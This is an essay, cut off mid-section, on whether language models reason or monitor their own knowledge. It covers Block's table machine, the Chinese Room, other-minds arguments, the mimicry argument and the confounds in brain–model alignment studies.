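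Block's main reply was that the machine's size doesn't matter. The behaviourist definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so it should hold in any universe we can coherently describe, just as bachelors are unmarried in all of them. One conceivable counterexample is therefore enough to refute it. In 1981 he also speculated that the machine might be physically possible, for instance if matter were infinitely divisible and a tape could store unlimited information. By 1995 he described it as only logically possible, which is still enough for his argument about the definition.

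The possibility of a table of stored replies does not make it a serious explanation of how any actual system works. A table with ten trillion entries could not hold a reply to every three-token opening remark, since there are 125 trillion of them. Suppose a model that fits on ordinary computers gives sensible answers throughout long conversations whose questions nobody could have predicted. The probability of this would be close to zero if the model used a table of that size, and much higher if it could work out replies to new questions. By Bayes' rule, the behaviour is then very strong evidence against a table.

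The questions have to be unpredictable, because a small lookup table can pass a published exam. Ruling out a complete table also leaves many other possibilities. Block imagined a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. A network might also store many fragments and recombine them. Behaviour within realistic memory limits shows that a system is doing something more economical than looking up whole conversations, but not whether it is reasoning.

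Some behaviourists want to include the memory limit in the definition of intelligence. Daniel Dennett told Block that he favoured this approach, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without the amount of searching growing exponentially. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the definition now restricts the processing. A tester who argues from memory limits makes a similar but smaller concession. They need to know how much the system can store, which they can't learn from its answers alone, though they don't need to know what steps it follows.

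### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used a different thought experiment to reach a more sweeping conclusion, that following a program is never enough for understanding. In the version that Block retells, you understand only English and work in a room where people push slips of Chinese writing under the door. You follow a library of English instructions for making marks on a scratch pad and choosing which Chinese characters to push back out. The instructions describe the symbol processing in the head of a real Chinese speaker, so the people outside receive sensible replies, even though you don't understand a word of the conversation.

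In what Searle called the systems reply, critics argued that the whole system of person, library and scratch pad might understand Chinese even if you don't, just as Bill's company might have sold uranium even if Bill never has. You are only one part of the system, doing the work of a computer's central processor.

Searle responded by asking you to imagine memorising the library and doing all the scratch work in your head. Now there seems to be nothing in the system except you, and you still don't understand Chinese. Block replied that the other parts haven't gone away, since you are carrying out their functions mentally. He imagined that you do this as a job, and that the Chinese speaker you are simulating decides to become a magician and makes plans in Chinese. When you go home at five o'clock, those plans are on hold until you return in the morning. Block thought two intelligent systems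 would share your body, and that your being unaware of the other one's thoughts would not show that it had none.

The systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't prove that the larger system understands Chinese. Block acknowledged that people will accept the reply only to the extent that they already find it plausible that thinking is symbol processing.

Searle and Block both deny that the right behaviour guarantees a mind, but they disagree about what studying the inner process could show. Searle supposes that his room runs the same program a Chinese speaker uses, and says that even this isn't enough for understanding. If he is right, researchers could trace every step a language model takes, find an exact match with a person's, and still have no proof that the model understood anything. Block objects only to the wrong kind of processing, so for him the same finding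 would strongly support the claim that the model was intelligent.

Block was less clear about which kinds of internal processing don't count as thinking. He also suspected that a computer would not be thinking if it predicted your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body, though he admitted he had given little argument for this. Calculating those paths is not elementary in the way that searching a table is, so his suspicion needs some other justification.

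### Have AI researchers repeated behaviourism's mistake?

Konigsberg applies the dispute to AI evaluation. Watson and his successors accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence, and Konigsberg argues that AI researchers inherited this restriction from Turing and built it into one benchmark after another. The restriction did little harm while the researchers' claims were modest. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did, and nobody involved claimed that it understood medicine. Language models can sit exams in almost any subject, so people now combine the scores and conclude that a model reasons or understands. In Konigsberg's view, these claims are far more ambitious but rest on the same kind of evidence.

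Konigsberg expresses this underdetermination with a set, *M*(*o*), which contains every mechanism that could have produced an output *o*. If *o* is the correct answer to a maths problem, *M*(*o*) includes reasoning, recall and exploiting a clue in the wording. The argument is the same as Block's, but it uses everyday mechanisms instead of an impossible table, which makes it more relevant to real systems.

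Psychologists were in a similar position until the late 1950s, when they began to infer inner processes from behaviour. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, followed by a picture of two. The children called them "wugs". They had never heard that plural, so they must have applied a rule for forming it. A strict behaviourist could record the answer but could not explain it by a rule in the child's head. Konigsberg wants AI researchers to make inferences like Berko's and to add evidence that she could not have collected, such as the effects of disabling part of a network or the way its abilities develop during training.

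But Berko's evidence was entirely behavioural, and so is some of the best evidence that Konigsberg cites about language models. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems without changing the answers. The scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg regards this as inconsistent with genuine reasoning. The researchers discovered it by asking questions and marking the answers, although Konigsberg says they could do so only by going beyond the behavioural framework. This is hard to reconcile with Konigsberg's claim that better benchmarks cannot overcome the problem, because a benchmark that includes irrelevant sentences is a better benchmark.

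The result is also less decisive than Konigsberg suggests. A pupil who understands arithmetic can still be distracted by a stray number, so we would need to know how often people make the same mistake. And we can infer little about 2026 models from a weakness in 2023 models.

A more moderate version of Konigsberg's thesis survives these criticisms. A score doesn't show which process produced it, so researchers should work out how a system that reasons would differ from one that memorises, then test for that difference. Konigsberg also asks people who say a model reasons to specify what finding would prove them wrong, as Gilestro asks of sceptics. Konigsberg admits that the comparison with psychology is imperfect. Psychologists assumed that people had inner processes of the relevant kind, whereas nobody has established that what happens inside a neural network deserves to be called reasoning.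 This uncertainty is a reason to investigate the network.

### "Just" predicting the next token

Some people think they already know enough about the inner process to say that a language model cannot think, because it is just a next-token predictor. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this sort of argument "Justaism" and complain that people who use it often fail to say which capacity the model lacks.

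This argument has the same problem as Vannacci's letter. Predicting tokens is a task, not a method, and both Block's table and a network that worked out every sum it encountered could do it. Someone who believes that the inner process decides whether a system is intelligent therefore has particular reason to reject the argument, because it ignores how their inner processes differ.

Hussain and colleagues use a joke about evolution to show that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, so one could say that human beings are "just next-child producers", but that description leaves out nearly everything interesting about us. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text. The example also doesn't show that training has given language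 models any cognitive capacities.

People wrote most of the training text, and they wrote it for reasons. A network that represented a writer's aims could predict the next word better than one that didn't, so training might favour such representations. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has done so in a particular model. It is also often inaccurate to say that a model is "just" trained to predict the next word, because developers train models further after this stage, for instance by using a fixed rule to reward correct answers. Most of the data and computing power still goes into predicting text, however.

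Another form of the dismissal is that a language model is just a machine. This argument is valid if cognition is human by definition, but then no discovery about machines could count against it. Hussain and colleagues point out that researchers learned a good deal about animals once they stopped reserving words such as "emotion" for people. A more cautious sceptic might accept that machines could think in principle but demand unusually strong evidence, because people readily see thought in programs like ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also make the opposite error, often preferring a human adviser to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Both tendencies are reasons to set the criteria in advance, as Gilestro proposes.

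The claim that a model just repeats memorised patterns is more substantial than the remark about tokens, because it concerns the inner process and could be true. Hussain and colleagues object that its supporters often give no evidence of how far the model relies on memory, and don't explain why memory should be incompatible with cognition, when people also rely on it in tasks meant to test reasoning. Block's machine is part of an answer to the second objection, since it has only memory and seems to have no intelligence. Real systems can combine memory with other processes, so a sceptic needs to show how much of a model's success depends on stored answers. If nearly all of it does, the model should fail on new problems that need the same method but have different answers.

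## The argument that we cannot verify other people's minds either

People who ask whether a language model reasons or only remembers seldom ask this about a colleague. When she says, "I'm not sure about that figure", we assume that she has noticed a gap in her own knowledge, and we don't ask for a brain scan first. Some people think it is unfair to demand more of a machine. Their argument has four premises:

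1. We attribute thought and self-knowledge to other people on the evidence of their behaviour.
2. We cannot inspect other people's minds, so behaviour is the only evidence we have.
3. Equal evidence deserves equal treatment.
4. Some AI systems behave as people do.

The conclusion is that we should attribute thought and self-knowledge to those AI systems too.

Turing (1950) used a version of this argument against Jefferson, and expected most people to drop Jefferson's objection rather than accept solipsism, the belief that no mind exists but one's own. He also answered the claim that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine solving an equation has the equation as its subject matter. A machine could likewise be its own subject matter if it observed the results of its behaviour and changed its program to do better. This modest kind of self-knowledge resembles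 the monitoring and control that Nelson and Narens later described.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a friendlier version of the argument in 1992. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would not need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind. Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to change that conclusion just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street turn this into a default rule that we should attribute a mind to anything that behaves as if it has one, until there is a good reason not to.

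The argument can also run in the opposite direction. Someone who is sure that no language model has self-knowledge can accept that the evidence is equal for people and models, and conclude that we have no right to attribute self-knowledge to other people. Similarly, a teacher can know that two identical essays deserve the same mark without knowing whether that mark should be high or low. Turing relied on his readers finding doubt about other people intolerable. But a reader who is confident about people and unsure about machines can instead deny that the evidence is equal.

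### Two meanings of "verify"

If verifying something means establishing it with certainty, nobody can verify that another person thinks. Anita Avramides, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, describes a sceptic who imagines that a demon or mad scientist has made everyone else an automaton that moves as people do. She calls this the "thick" problem of other minds and contrasts it with the "thin" problem of everyday mistakes, such as misjudging whether a friend is annoyed. The philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that telepathy would be "no better than the telephone" for solving the thick problem, because if I had your experiences they would be mine.

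Verifying a claim can also mean finding ordinary scientific support for it, which comes in degrees. In that sense, we verify claims about other people's minds all the time. If a friend says she remembers the way and then leads us to the right house, that supports her claim. Psychologists test how well people monitor their memory by comparing their confidence with their later scores. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* pointed out that we can lack direct knowledge of another mind and still know something about it.

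The argument seems strongest when we don't separate the different meanings of its terms. The premise that we attribute thought on the evidence of behaviour can only mean that behaviour supports the attribution, because behaviour never gives certainty. The premise that we can't inspect other minds is true if inspection means seeing another person's thoughts directly, but we still have evidence besides behaviour, such as what we know about people's bodies, brains and histories. The premise about equal treatment is reasonable if "equal evidence" means equal support, but not if it means only that both conclusions are uncertain. We can't be certain that a scheduled train will run tomorrow or that a lottery ticket will win, but only the train is likely enough to plan around. So the fact that we can't verify thought in other people gives no reason to treat people and machines alike. Justifying equal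 treatment would require showing that the ordinary evidence is about equally strong for both.

### How we know that other people have minds

The strength of behavioural evidence depends partly on how we know about other minds. In 1865, John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have feelings. They have bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that a body is a precondition of having feelings. They also behave in ways that he knew, again from his own case, feelings cause. A language model resembles a person at most in its behaviour.

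Critics complained that Mill generalised from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares this to noticing a box of tissues in one car and concluding that two hundred others on the freeway have one too. Alec Hyslop, who defends the argument from analogy, thinks one case can be enough if it shows a causal connection. But he warns against assuming that similar behaviour must have similar causes, because another person's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. He relies instead on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. States of my body cause my mental states, so similar bodily states in other people should cause similar mental states in them. This reasoning applies to a computer only if what happens inside it resembles what happens inside a brain in the relevant respects.

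Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. In the example of the cars, the engine under one bonnet explains why that car moves, so it is a much better reason to think the other cars have engines than the tissues were to think the others have tissues. Minds likewise explain what people do. Robert Pargetter considered rival explanations, including that God works other people like puppets and that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and found them implausible. He also thought the inference could extend to species that behave and feel quite differently from us, so it doesn't exclude machines in advance. However, a language model's behaviour has a rival explanation less far-fetched than divine puppetry, which is that the model learned to write like a person from what people had written.

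Both arguments assume that we infer a hidden mind from behaviour, as we infer a particle from its traces. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned this picture. He distinguished symptoms from criteria. A raised pulse might be a symptom of pain, because experience has taught us that the two go together. Groaning and clutching an injured leg are closer to criteria, because we learn what "pain" means partly by learning to use the word in such cases. Wittgenstein wrote of another person, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." On this view, we treat our neighbours as having minds without first collecting evidence that they do.

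Philosophers disagree about what follows from this. Crispin Wright holds that we can reasonably say someone is in pain when the criteria are satisfied and we know of nothing that defeats the claim, much like the default rule that Grzankowski and colleagues propose for AI. The practice may already be spreading to machines. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism’s Revenge*, cites a survey of 300 Americans in which about two-thirds gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. If enough people said that models "feel unsure", the phrase might acquire an accepted use, but that would not show whether a model's stated confidence depends on its own state or only on the length of the question. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor made a similar point against Wittgenstein's followers in 1965. They argued that a child who learns mental words also learns to explain behaviour with them, and that we can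 judge those explanations as scientists judge theories about particles they can't observe.

### How well we know ourselves

Mill's analogy starts from what I know about my own mind. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, thought it a "fundamental error" to suppose that we learn what thoughts and feelings are from our own case. If I named a private feeling and nobody else could check how I used the name, there would be no difference between using it correctly and only seeming to.

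The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised a more practical doubt in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people make large mistakes about their own current experience, even when they reflect on it patiently. In one of his examples, a person keeps their eyes fixed on a point ahead, holds a playing card out to one side and moves it slowly towards the centre of their view. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can identify it. They had thought they saw a wide area clearly, but they see only a small area in any detail.

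If Schwitzgebel is right, a person's self-report is weaker evidence than Mill assumed, and a model's mistakes about itself don't by themselves set it apart from us. People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. But this doesn't make human and machine reports equally good evidence. An inaccurate report can still be informative if it changes with what it describes, as the reading on a slow watch changes with the time. A stopped watch gives no information about the time, even when it happens to be right. People who misjudge how much they see clearly may still be quite good at telling whether they know someone's name. We have to test a model's reports to find out whether they are informative too.

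### What else we know about people

Konigsberg objects that Turing treated two very different bodies of evidence as the same. When someone says they are in pain, we have other reasons to believe them. They have a nervous system that responds to injury and a body that can be injured in the way they describe. They learned the word "pain" during a childhood in which they were sometimes hurt, and they share our ancestry as creatures for whom pain aids survival. When a machine makes the same report, we have only the report. Konigsberg also notes that Jefferson's lecture went further than the passage Turing quoted, since Jefferson thought understanding depended on a history of sensing and feeling.

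This is a good objection to the premise that behaviour is our only evidence, but we still need behavioural evidence. *Beyond computational equivalence* (Palminteri and Wu, 2026) points out that scientists usually learn which brain activity goes with which mental state by comparing it with what people do and say. After that, brain activity can be evidence on its own, and doctors can look for it in patients too paralysed to move even their eyes. Konigsberg's objection also shows only that we have less evidence about machines. A machine's lack of a childhood removes one reason to believe its report, but doesn't show that the report is false.

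Palminteri and Wu use Bayes' rule to show how an observer can apply the same standard to a person and a machine and still reach different conclusions. They write about consciousness, but the calculation works equally well for metacognition. Suppose some behaviour is ten times as likely from a system that monitors its own thinking as from one that doesn't. Observing that behaviour multiplies the odds that the system monitors its thinking by ten, whether it is a person or a machine. If the odds for a person were 99 to 1 beforehand, they become 990 to 1. If the odds for a machine were 1 to 99, they become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

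The argument then depends on whether the starting odds are fair. Palminteri and Wu give machine consciousness low starting odds because language models are physically very different from us and nobody knows of a conscious machine. Those reasons are weaker for metacognition, at least if the word means keeping track of one's own errors and acting on them. Engineers already build devices with a little of this ability. A phone's map, for example, draws a wider circle when the phone's estimate of its position is less reliable. So a sceptic should not simply apply the very low odds for consciousness to metacognition.

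The premise that AI systems behave as people do also needs checking. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. *Deflating Deflationism* discusses a riddle that may be an example. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the injured boy says, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died in the crash.

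But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Other odd failures may have little to do with reasoning. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", probably because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. A more important difference for self-reports is that a model can take on any number of characters on command, as Palminteri and Wu note. It will write as a confident surgeon or a nervous student if asked, which makes it harder to tell whose uncertainty it is reporting.

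### The gaming problem and the mimicry argument

Training affects the other half of the Bayesian calculation, which is how likely the behaviour would be if the system lacked the capacity. A model trained on human writing can produce the signs by which we recognise thought and feeling, whether or not it has the states those signs indicate in people, and it needn't intend to deceive anyone. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Palminteri and Wu compare it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

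Suppose, for illustration, that a model would write "I'm not sure" after a hard question with probability 0.9 if it monitored its own knowledge and 0.8 if it didn't. The remark then favours monitoring by a ratio of only 1.125, which would raise someone's confidence that the model monitors itself from 50% to about 53%.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober developed a related argument about mimicry in 2024. A hoverfly has a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting. Stripes are useful evidence of a sting as long as most striped insects are wasps, but they are weaker evidence once we know that an insect's stripes evolved because they resemble a wasp's. Similarly, human-like talk is weaker evidence of a mind in a system that acquired it by copying human talk.

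This argument does not require minds to be biological. Shevlin imagines that we befriend an alien species with its own science and art, then discover that its brains are so unlike ours that our best theories imply it has no conscious experience. He notes that a language model's behaviour, unlike the aliens', derives from ours. If the aliens had developed a word for doubt before they met us, they could not have copied it from us. A supporter of the mimicry argument can therefore accept the aliens' self-reports as evidence while discounting similar reports from a language model.

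*Tractatus de Conscientia* (2026), a sketch of a theory of consciousness, therefore treats reports alone as weak evidence in machines and gives more weight to structure and causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an AI might have a mind very unlike a human one, which could make the usual analogies with behaviour unreliable. A machine that monitored its own processing might report this in ways we would not recognise, or not report it at all.

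### Replies to the mimicry argument

One reply is that children also learn to say "I'm not sure" from other people, and nobody concludes that they are never unsure. But adults teach a child the phrase when she hesitates or gets things wrong, so her use of it can come to depend on whether she is unsure. A model first learns the phrase from writing about other people's uncertainty. Later training could connect it to the model's own errors, for instance by rewarding the model for expressing doubt when its answer is wrong. Experiments would have to show whether a particular model's training has done this.

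Grzankowski and colleagues reply more generally that an explanation in terms of training removes the need for a mental explanation only if the two compete and the training explanation is better. Often they don't compete, since a model could learn to predict text partly by learning to add. The training explanation may also be uninformative, because "it learned to predict text" fits whatever the model writes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the training explanation is a serious rival when a model describes conscious experiences.

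Statements of confidence fall between these cases. Copying can easily explain why a model says "I am 90% sure". It is a poorer explanation if the model's confidence rises and falls with its own accuracy on new questions, especially questions that people find easy and the model finds hard. Human writing contains plenty about what people find difficult, but much less about the mistakes of a model that did not yet exist. Even then, the model might be responding only to some feature of the questions, such as their length.

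Palminteri and Wu answer the gaming problem in a similar way. They would estimate how often training alone produces a behaviour, then look for tests on which a system with the capacity would do something different. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defends a related principle when discussing whether an AI could have its own ethics. If the simplest explanation of an AI's sustained and novel moral behaviour is that it can reason and reflect, the mere possibility of a perfect mimic is no reason to withhold that conclusion. This is a good answer to the objection that a mimic is always conceivable, but it is less effective against the mimicry argument, which holds that imitation is a likely explanation of a language model's words, given how it learned them.

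Another reply is that the premise that we cannot inspect other minds is, in one respect, less true of models than of people. Brain scanners average over many thousands of nerve cells, and electrodes in a living person reach only a tiny fraction of the brain. Researchers with full access to a language model can record every activation, change any of them and run the same question again from exactly the same starting point. They could also train a new model on text with people's remarks about confidence removed, although it would be hard to find them all. Outsiders can't do most of this with models that companies keep private, so they may find such a model as hard to inspect as Harnad's pen-pal.

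Researchers can have all of a language model's weights and activations without understanding what they do. Palminteri and Wu regard language models as black boxes, like brains, although they expect research to make the models gradually less opaque. But an experimenter can learn something by changing part of a network without understanding the whole. If altering an activation changes the model's stated confidence while the question stays the same, that stated confidence depends on something inside the model. The experimenter must still find out whether the activation represents how reliable the answer is or only how confident the reply should sound.

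## The claim that brains and computers share the machinery of thought

If brains and language models worked in the same way, we wouldn't need to test a model's statements of confidence so carefully. People's doubts often come from monitoring their own memory. A model's doubts would then probably have the same source, and we could interpret them much as we interpret a colleague's.

People who say that brains and computers share this machinery may be making any of four claims, which run here from the weakest to the strongest:

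1. Brains and computers both compute.
2. They compute the same functions, so the same inputs lead to the same outputs.
3. They use the same steps or representations to do so.
4. They have similar parts in a similar arrangement.

The earlier example of adding 47 and 38 shows how these claims differ. The child who carried a digit and the child who counted up computed the same function by different steps. The pocket calculator followed much the same steps as the child who carried, but had different parts.

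Anyone who infers similar inner causes from similar behaviour assumes that brains and computers share steps and representations. Showing that both compute, or even that they compute the same function, isn't enough to support that inference.

### From simplified nerve cells to functionalism

The idea that brains compute is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that either fires or stays silent, depending on how many of its inputs are active. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active before it fires, and "or" if it needs only one. Some inputs can stop a cell from firing, which gives "not". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these cells could compute any combination of these operations.

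Real nerve cells are far more complicated, so this result was about what brains might compute. It also tells us little about what a brain has in common with a language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that deep neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Two networks built from the same basic parts can therefore learn entirely different things.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally causes and that leads to distress and attempts to escape. An octopus could therefore be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. Computational functionalists describe the role as a computation. On their view, as Palminteri and Wu explain, a cognitive process consists of the operations that turn inputs into outputs,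 whether neurons, transistors or pencils on paper carry them out. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that different physical systems can carry out the same process.

If thought can run on different materials, as multiple realisability holds, then being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from thinking. But multiple realisability also weakens the case for thinking machines, because if very different mechanisms can do the same job, similar behaviour is a poorer reason to expect similar mechanisms.

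Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a language model or other large pretrained network may solve the same task as a person while using different representations or search strategies. Even the claim that its behaviour matches ours can depend on an assumption. People take longer to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 2 and 9. Researchers have found a similar effect of distance in models by assuming that the distance between a model's internal representations of two numbers corresponds to a person's response time. Shah and colleagues call this assumption a linking hypothesis, and warn that a close match under one such hypothesis may disappear under another.

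Palminteri and Wu argue that checking directly whether a model performs the brain's computations, instead of relying on behaviour, requires an explicit theory of what the brain computes and a model transparent enough for researchers to look for the same computation in it. They think researchers have neither in the case of consciousness. A theory of what the brain computes would itself depend on behavioural evidence, as the interpretation of brain activity does, so comparing a model with a brain can add to that evidence but can't replace it.

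### How to compare a model with a brain

In a typical comparison, people lie in a scanner and read sentences. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers give the same sentences to a language model and record its activations at one layer. For each voxel, they fit a regression, which multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. They choose the weights that bring the total closest to the voxel's response, usually with a penalty on large weights. They then use those weights to predict the responses to sentences they left out of the fitting.

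One common score compares the error of these predictions with the error from always guessing the average response:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model's predictions / squared error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 4 and the model's predictions give 3, R² is 0.25, which means the model accounts for a quarter of the variation. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing the average.

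No model could predict all of the variation, because brain recordings are noisy. A person who reads the same sentence twice produces two different recordings. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could achieve on those recordings. If the ceiling is 0.2 and a model scores 0.1, the model has explained 10% of the variation, which is half of the explainable amount.

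Because researchers fit new weights for every voxel, a high score means that the activations contain information that predicts the brain's response. It doesn't mean that any part of the model corresponds to the voxel, or that the brain produced its response through the same steps as the model. Similarly, you could use a thermometer in a nearby town to predict how busy a beach will be, even though thermometers and crowds work differently.

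### The high scores

In the best-known comparison, published in 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. Two sets came from scanners, one while people read short passages and the other while five people listened to stories. The third came from electrodes on the brains of five people who read 52 sentences. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, report that OpenAI's GPT2-XL scored highest and explained 100% of the explainable variation in one set. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights, which had learned nothing, also predicted brain activity well. Some researchers speculated that the transformer, the network design these models use, was brain-like even before training.

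In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for more specific similarities. They recorded brain activity through electrodes in nine patients listening to a half-hour podcast, and reported that the activity carried information about the next word before the patients heard it, and that a later response reflected how surprising the word was. A language model also predicts each word before it arrives, so this is better evidence of a shared step than a single overall score, although brains and models could still make their predictions in different ways.

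More recent work gets higher scores by organising the model's activations first. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted a model's internal features into 270 groups by the tasks that activated them, then used the groups' activity to predict the brain responses of people listening to autobiographical stories. Across ten brain areas involved in language, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.407. It was 0.367 with more standard ways of using a language model's activations, and 0.123 with only the rate at which words arrived.

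A correlation of 0.407 corresponds to about 17% of the variation. Whether that is a strong result depends on the noise ceiling, but it is a large improvement over word rate. Sun and colleagues also found that the groups that best predicted a brain area tended to have descriptions resembling that area's known functions. This is weaker evidence, because two systems can both fit the label "memory retrieval" but retrieve memories in different ways. Sun and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't imply biological equivalence.

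These results are about understanding language, which is only part of thinking. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) tested models of eight sizes at 34 points during training. Their match with the brain's language areas developed along with their grasp of linguistic rules. It was less closely related to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving later in training. A close match with the language areas may therefore be some evidence of how a model handles grammar, but much weaker evidence of how it solves a problem or judges its own answer.

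### Why a high score can mislead

Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's team had used, concentrating on the one in which people read short passages. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random between the data for fitting the regression and the data for testing it, so neighbouring sentences from one passage were often separated. Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar, so a regression could do well using only information about which passage a test sentence came from.

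To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor with no information about language, only which passage each sentence belonged to and how close together the sentences were. With the random split, it scored higher than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for about 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in another. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers reversed, and the middle layers went from predicting brain activity worst to predicting it best.

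They also found a simple reason for the success of untrained models. A sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the brain responses at least as well as those two facts combined with an untrained GPT2-XL. The untrained network carried both kinds of information by accident. Its design added a small positive amount to the activations for every token, so the total increased with sentence length, and it also labelled each token with its position. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no voxel where adding the untrained network to length and position improved the prediction.

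Trained models did somewhat better, but simple features again explained much of their score: sentence length, sentence position and a fixed representation of each word's meaning. Representations of word sense and sentence structure added a small amount. Brains and models both seem to carry information about words in context, but this accounts for far less of the score than the headline figure of 100% suggests.

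A larger review, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, reached a similar conclusion after testing a wide range of models and methods on three sets of recordings. Simple signals such as position and word rate were competitive with trained models and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones. In the version published in *Nature Communications*, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song conclude more moderately that these mistakes account for some of the apparent match, and that many studies avoid them.

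Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had made a related complaint about models of vision in 2022. They argued that predicting brain responses to a large collection of photographs doesn't show which features of the photographs matter. To find out, experimenters have to change one feature at a time. Models that predict brain responses well often fail to reproduce what psychologists have found in such experiments.

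Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin identified a logical mistake in 2023. Some researchers assume that if a model and a brain share machinery, their activity will match, and when they find a match, they conclude that the machinery is shared. This is like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed it.

A match between a language model and the brain is some evidence that they share machinery. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the match would be if they didn't. If a list of word meanings and sentence lengths predicts brain activity nearly as well as the language model does, a match was likely anyway and should barely change our minds.

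### Controls that make a match more informative

The most basic control is to test predictions on passages or stories not used in the fitting, as Feghhi and colleagues did. Researchers can then put simple features such as length, position and word rate into the regression first and report only how much the model improves the prediction. This makes it less likely that a high score comes from something trivial.

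*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) tested several other explanations for the match. A regression with many activations to choose from might find a match by chance, but the correlations remained after the researchers compressed the activations into fewer numbers. They also remained under new similarity measures, and they depended on training the models on human language. The whole match is therefore hard to dismiss as a by-product of a large network, though a model could learn a good deal about human language without processing it as people do.

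A more demanding test uses the relationships between brain areas. Each visual area in the human brain resembles some other areas more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. A model that accurately captures one area should reproduce that area's pattern of resemblance to the rest. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that even top-ranked models of vision often failed this test, and that models with nearly equal scores on the usual measure could differ sharply on this one. The test covered only vision, so it doesn't settle anything about language.

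*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than similar models whose activations still resembled brain activity. Whatever produces the resemblance therefore seems to be useful for language. But it could be information that any competent system needs, such as which noun a verb goes with, and two systems can process the same information through different steps.

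### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside language models for an organisation that neuroscientists had already proposed for the brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and mostly unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it. The theory holds that this is the information people can report and deliberately reason with.

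Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first needed to identify which words a model's activations could lead it to produce. They calculated how a small change to the activations at each layer would affect the words the model produced at that point or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gave, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activation that tends to make the model produce it. The averaging removes patterns that lead to a word only in one unusual context. They called the method the Jacobian lens, and used the term J-space for the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these patterns. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

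The researchers then tested whether the model used the J-space to reason. They asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern was active in the middle layers. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and 54% of the time in a smaller model.

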